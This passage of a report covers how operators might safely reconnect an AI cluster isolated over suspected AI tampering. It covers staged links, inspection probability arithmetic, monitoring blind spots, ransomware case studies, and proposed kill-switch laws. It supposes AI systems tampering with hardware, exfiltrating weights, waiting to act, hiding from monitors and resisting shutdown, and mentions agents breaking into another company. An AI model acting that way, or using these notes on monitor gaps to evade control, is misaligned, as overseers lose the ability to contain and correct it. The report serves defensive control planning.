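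Unlike inspection, rebuilding replaces altered files even if staff never notice the changes. It does not help if the baseline contains the problem, so staff have to leave a suspect model out of the rebuild.

Reconnecting in stages limits the damage if the clean-up missed something, but it does not remove what was missed. An operator who skipped the rebuild and relied on stages would let an AI wait for the best time to act. For most owners with a good baseline, the best plan is to rebuild first and then reconnect in stages.

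### Reconnecting in stages

A cautious operator could open the links in this order:

1. Logs go out over a one-way link, and nothing comes in.
2. Staff download updates elsewhere, check them and carry them in.
3. A few servers answer text requests from known customers, and no program on the cluster can open an outside connection by itself.
4. More servers join, with the load rising slowly, as it did after Meta's outage.
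5. Ordinary connections return, with links to other data centres last.

The limits should make a serious escape slow. If the outgoing link in the third stage carries at most 1 megabit a second, sending out the example model's weights would take more than 18 days. The link could still carry about 31,000 tokens a second, the output of six copies of the model on 48 chips. A smaller program or a stolen password could also get out quickly, so somebody has to monitor the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume. The cluster must not be able to reconfigure the device that enforces the limit.

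The cut-off should work even if nobody makes a decision. For example, a timer outside the cluster could cut the link every four hours unless a named person renewed it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, suggested something similar for chips, which would run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The centre says versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports, but its automatic stop failed in September, so an operator still needs a person beside a manual switch.

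The right length for each stage is hard to determine. A one-week stage would probably have exposed OpenAI's July problem, which appeared within hours, but missed the September one, which came 23 days after the company's largest run restarted. No length is safe against an AI that waits, so the limits at each stage should keep any harm to a level the operator could accept if the clean-up had failed.

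### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose an operator believes there is a 30 per cent chance of hidden tampering, and that an inspection would find it 80 per cent of the time. If the inspection finds nothing, what is the chance that the cluster has still been tampered with?

It helps to imagine 1,000 clusters in the same position. In 300 of them the AI has tampered with something, and the inspection finds this in 240. The other 60 pass, along with the 700 that are clean. So 60 of the 760 clusters that pass have hidden tampering, or about 7.9 per cent. As a formula, with p for the chance beforehand and d for the share of tampering that the inspection catches:

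chance that remains = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This assumes that the inspection never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly failed one clean cluster in ten, the chance of tampering after a pass would be 8.7 per cent, so false alarms matter much less here than missed tampering.

A second inspection can reduce the chance further, but only if it can find what the first one missed.

| Inspections passed | Tampered clusters left | All clusters left | Remaining chance |
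|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| One | 60 | 760 | 7.9% |
| Two, fully independent | 12 | 712 | 1.7% |
| Two, where the second cannot see half of what the first missed | 36 | 736 | 4.9% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 60 | 760 | 7.9% |

Shared blind spots are a problem in AI monitoring. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks and ran the trial ten times. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. If each trial had independently caught a random 20 per cent of the attacks, only about four would have escaped all ten trials, so repeating the same check added far less than the number of trials would suggest.

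Two inspections are more likely to be independent if they use different people, tools and physical methods. One team might check signed attestation reports while another removes memory chips from a sample of servers and reads them directly. If an altered drive does not report on its firmware, running the attestation software a second time would miss it again.

The operator also needs some basis for the figure of 80 per cent. A separate team could plant harmless changes on spare equipment and count how many the inspectors find. If the inspectors find 40 out of 50, the true detection rate for changes of that kind is probably between 67 and 89 per cent, and a clean result on the cluster would leave a chance of tampering between 4.5 and 12 per cent. An AI's changes may be harder to find than the team's, so the true rate could be lower still.

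The starting estimate matters as much as the inspection.

| Chance before | Inspection catches 50% | Inspection catches 80% | Inspection catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 42.9% | 23.1% | 7.0% |

If investigators trace the original alarm to a broken meter, and independent records support that finding, the starting estimate of the chance of tampering might fall to 1 per cent. One clean inspection would then lower it to about 0.2 per cent, and a full rebuild may be unnecessary. All these percentages refer to tampering with the cluster, not to whether the model is safe.

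### Comparing the cost of waiting with the remaining risk

To decide whether to wait, the operator can compare the cost of more time offline with the expected loss from reconnecting, which is the remaining chance of tampering multiplied by the damage it could cause. Suppose each day offline costs the owner $10 million, and reconnecting a tampered cluster would cause $1 billion of damage. After one clean inspection, the remaining chance of tampering is 7.9 per cent, so the expected loss is $79 million. Waiting more than about eight days would therefore cost more than it could save, even if it removed all the risk.

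A second independent inspection that took four days would cost $40 million. It would catch 48 (6.3 per cent) of the 760 clusters that passed the first inspection. The table shows what this would be worth for different losses.

| Loss if a tampered cluster reconnects | Expected loss after one inspection | Average loss the second inspection prevents | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $16 million | $13 million | No |
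| $1 billion | $79 million | $63 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $7.9 billion | $6.3 billion | Yes |

The break-even point is a loss of about $630 million. It would be somewhat higher if the calculation included the cost of rebuilding the clusters that fail the second inspection.

The 30 per cent starting estimate is a guess, and at $1 billion, whether the second inspection is worth its cost depends on that guess. With a starting estimate of 10 per cent, the inspection prevents only $17 million of loss on average, which is less than it costs. With 60 per cent, it prevents about $185 million. At $100 billion, the inspection is worth doing under all three estimates, so the operator can order it without deciding which is right.

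When the loss is that large, however, passing two inspections is not enough. The remaining 1.7 per cent risk is still an expected loss of $1.7 billion, the cost of 170 days offline. A 30-day rebuild would cost $300 million, so it would be worth doing if it removed even a fifth of that risk.

Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed price is a poor way to decide when the possible losses are ones that money cannot repair, such as many deaths. The operator can instead set a maximum acceptable chance. If the limit were one in 10,000, the cluster in the example would have to pass six fully independent inspections, each catching 80 per cent of tampering. Probably no one has six ways of inspecting a cluster that share no blind spots, so a limit that strict points to rebuilding with new parts or never reconnecting.

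The owner pays for the days offline, but much of the damage from a bad reconnection could fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. An owner who counts only its own losses will therefore reconnect too early, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the owner alone.

### Ireland's Health Service Executive, 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, had to reconnect a national network after a ransomware attack. The HSE published an independent review of the attack by the consultancy PwC in December 2021.

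The attackers got in on 18 March 2021, after somebody opened a malicious spreadsheet, and spent eight weeks in the network. On 13 May the HSE's antivirus supplier warned of unresolved threats on at least 16 systems. The security team had the servers restarted, but this did not remove the attackers, who set off the ransomware early the next morning.

The HSE switched off its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. On 20 May the attackers released a decryption key without receiving a ransom, which let staff begin decrypting the servers. The HSE restored systems largely in order of clinical need, and each one had to pass security checks before it rejoined the network. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, the HSE had decrypted all its servers and restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

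PwC found that the HSE had no list of its most important applications, so staff had to set priorities during the emergency. The review also concluded that without the decryption key, recovery would have taken much longer and the HSE might have lost data permanently, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. An AI cluster's owner could face both problems, and can prepare by keeping a short list of what to restore first and an offline copy of everything on that list.

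### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Criminals entered its systems on 12 February 2024 through a remote-access portal that required only a password, and launched ransomware on 21 February. UnitedHealth cut the connections to Change's data centres. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the US Congress in May that the company had since rebuilt Change's data centre network and core services, changed credentials and replaced thousands of laptops.

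UnitedHealth could not reconnect Change by itself, because each partner controlled its own end of the link. Soon after the attack, the American Hospital Association advised hospitals to consider disconnecting from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes Change, until somebody independent judged it safe to reconnect. Electronic prescribing was working again by 7 March and the payments platform by 15 March, and UnitedHealth began reconnecting customers to its claims software on 18 March. But partners were not necessarily ready to use a service once it was available again. Each had to weigh the security assurances it had received against its own unpaid claims, and some had already moved to competitors.

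Letting partners decide for themselves whether to reconnect is a useful safeguard for AI clusters too. A cloud provider, another data centre or a large customer can refuse even if the owner is impatient. This helps only if the partner sees the evidence, and partners that depend on the service may be as impatient as the owner. At least one person judging the evidence should therefore lose nothing from further delay.

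### When the suspect is an AI

The HSE and UnitedHealth wanted to remove intruders and restore the software they had chosen. The owner of an AI cluster may instead have to give up the model it chose to run, because the model itself is the suspected threat, even though customers are waiting for it. Cleaning everything else and then reloading the same model would bring the threat back.

After a ransom demand, responders know that an attack took place, but a suspect AI may never do anything that shows whether there was one. Its owner may have to decide about reconnecting while still unsure, which is why the starting estimate in the inspection arithmetic is so hard to choose.

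The search for copies of the AI on outside computers should finish before the cluster is reconnected. If a copy exists, reconnecting even a clean cluster would let that copy attack a large supply of chips.

Recovery also sometimes depends on help from the attacker. The HSE could test the criminals' decryption key on copies of its files and see whether they opened correctly. An AI might likewise offer a list of everything it had changed, or a program to undo the changes. Investigators could check the items on the list but not whether the list was complete, so the AI's help should not lower their estimate of hidden tampering. They also should not run its repair program on the cluster.

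### Who may order isolation, and who may lift it

A company should make a cluster harder to reconnect than to isolate. Any trained person on duty should be able to isolate it, but reconnecting it should require unanimous approval from several people who report to different managers. The manager whose unit is losing revenue should give evidence but not vote.

Governments have begun to consider their own powers to intervene. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to take proportionate action after a "covered incident". That action could include stopping a model from answering requests, ending users' access or shutting the model down. The secretary would first have to consult the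 Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

Covered incidents include an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown order, concealing its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell users as far as practical, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would then verify this, for instance by inspecting the site. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

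The bill doesn't specify when an order ends or what a company must prove before it restarts. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These routes let a company argue that the order was wrong, but the bill has no procedure for a company that accepts the order, cleans its cluster and wants to reconnect. CISA's inspection would check only whether the company has obeyed, which is much easier to establish than whether the cluster is safe. An order could fix this by listing from the start the conditions for lifting it.

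The bill's definitions might also miss some clusters. The bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Lawyers could argue over whether that covers an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack began in a test, but it is hard to call the test controlled after the agents broke into another company.

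Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that an open-ended rule could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause delay. The objection stopped the fast track but did not formally defeat the bill. Kennedy did not say who would decide whether to turn a model back on.

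Neither bill seemed close to becoming law that month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on three AI bills, including Kennedy's. On 28 September, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

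California has so far only asked for advice. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It took effect at once but gives nobody the power to shut down a model. It told state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including whether to require a kill switch that an independent organisation would keep testing. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Five days after signing the order, he named experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

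The order does not mention restarting, but it gives the state until 1 May 2027 to set criteria for approving independent organisations that examine AI systems. These organisations could eventually provide the second inspection that a reconnection needs. Until then, operators have to find their own inspectors and show that those inspectors are independent.

In the UK, legislators rejected an amendment on emergency AI shutdown, so it created no rule for restarting either.

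For now, an operator would largely have to write its own rules for reconnecting. If a government ordered the isolation, the operator should get written permission from the same authority before opening a link, even if no law sets out how to request it.

### A checklist for reconnection

The operator should name the people in the last column before an emergency, and no one should sign off on their own work. If any line lacks a signature, the links stay disconnected.

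| Before the links open | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators have explained the alarm, or listed what they still cannot explain | A timeline from off-site logs, including alerts that staff dismissed | Head of the investigation |
| No unexplained computing took place after the freeze | Handwritten readings from separate power meters, compared with the outside recorder | Power engineer |
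| The suspect model and its relatives are off the cluster, and the search elsewhere is finished | Fingerprints of every model in storage, and results of a direct search of other sites and accounts | Head of model security |
| Firmware is correct on every device that will return | Attestation reports checked on a clean machine, and a list of parts rewritten, replaced or removed | Hardware security lead |
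| Software and data come from the trusted baseline | Matching off-site fingerprints, and a named reviewer for each exception | Data manager |
| Old passwords and keys no longer work | Failed test logins with the old credentials, including keys that sign login passes | Identity manager |
| Security fixes are up to date | A list of installed versions compared with the suppliers' current lists | Software security lead |
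| A second inspection found nothing and did not share the first one's blind spots | A comparison of both teams' methods, and each team's score on planted changes | Outside inspector |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | The probability and cost calculation, with low and high guesses | Risk officer who does not report to the unit losing revenue |
| Each partner agrees to reconnect | Written acceptance from every organisation at the other end of a link | That organisation's security chief |
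| The limits and the cut-off work | A timed drill in which staff close the link by hand and the timer closes it without them | Network engineer |
| No government order forbids reconnection | A written release, or written advice that no order applies | Chief lawyer |
| The first stage may begin | All the signatures above, the stage's limits and the date it ends | Chief executive and outside inspector, either of whom can refuse |
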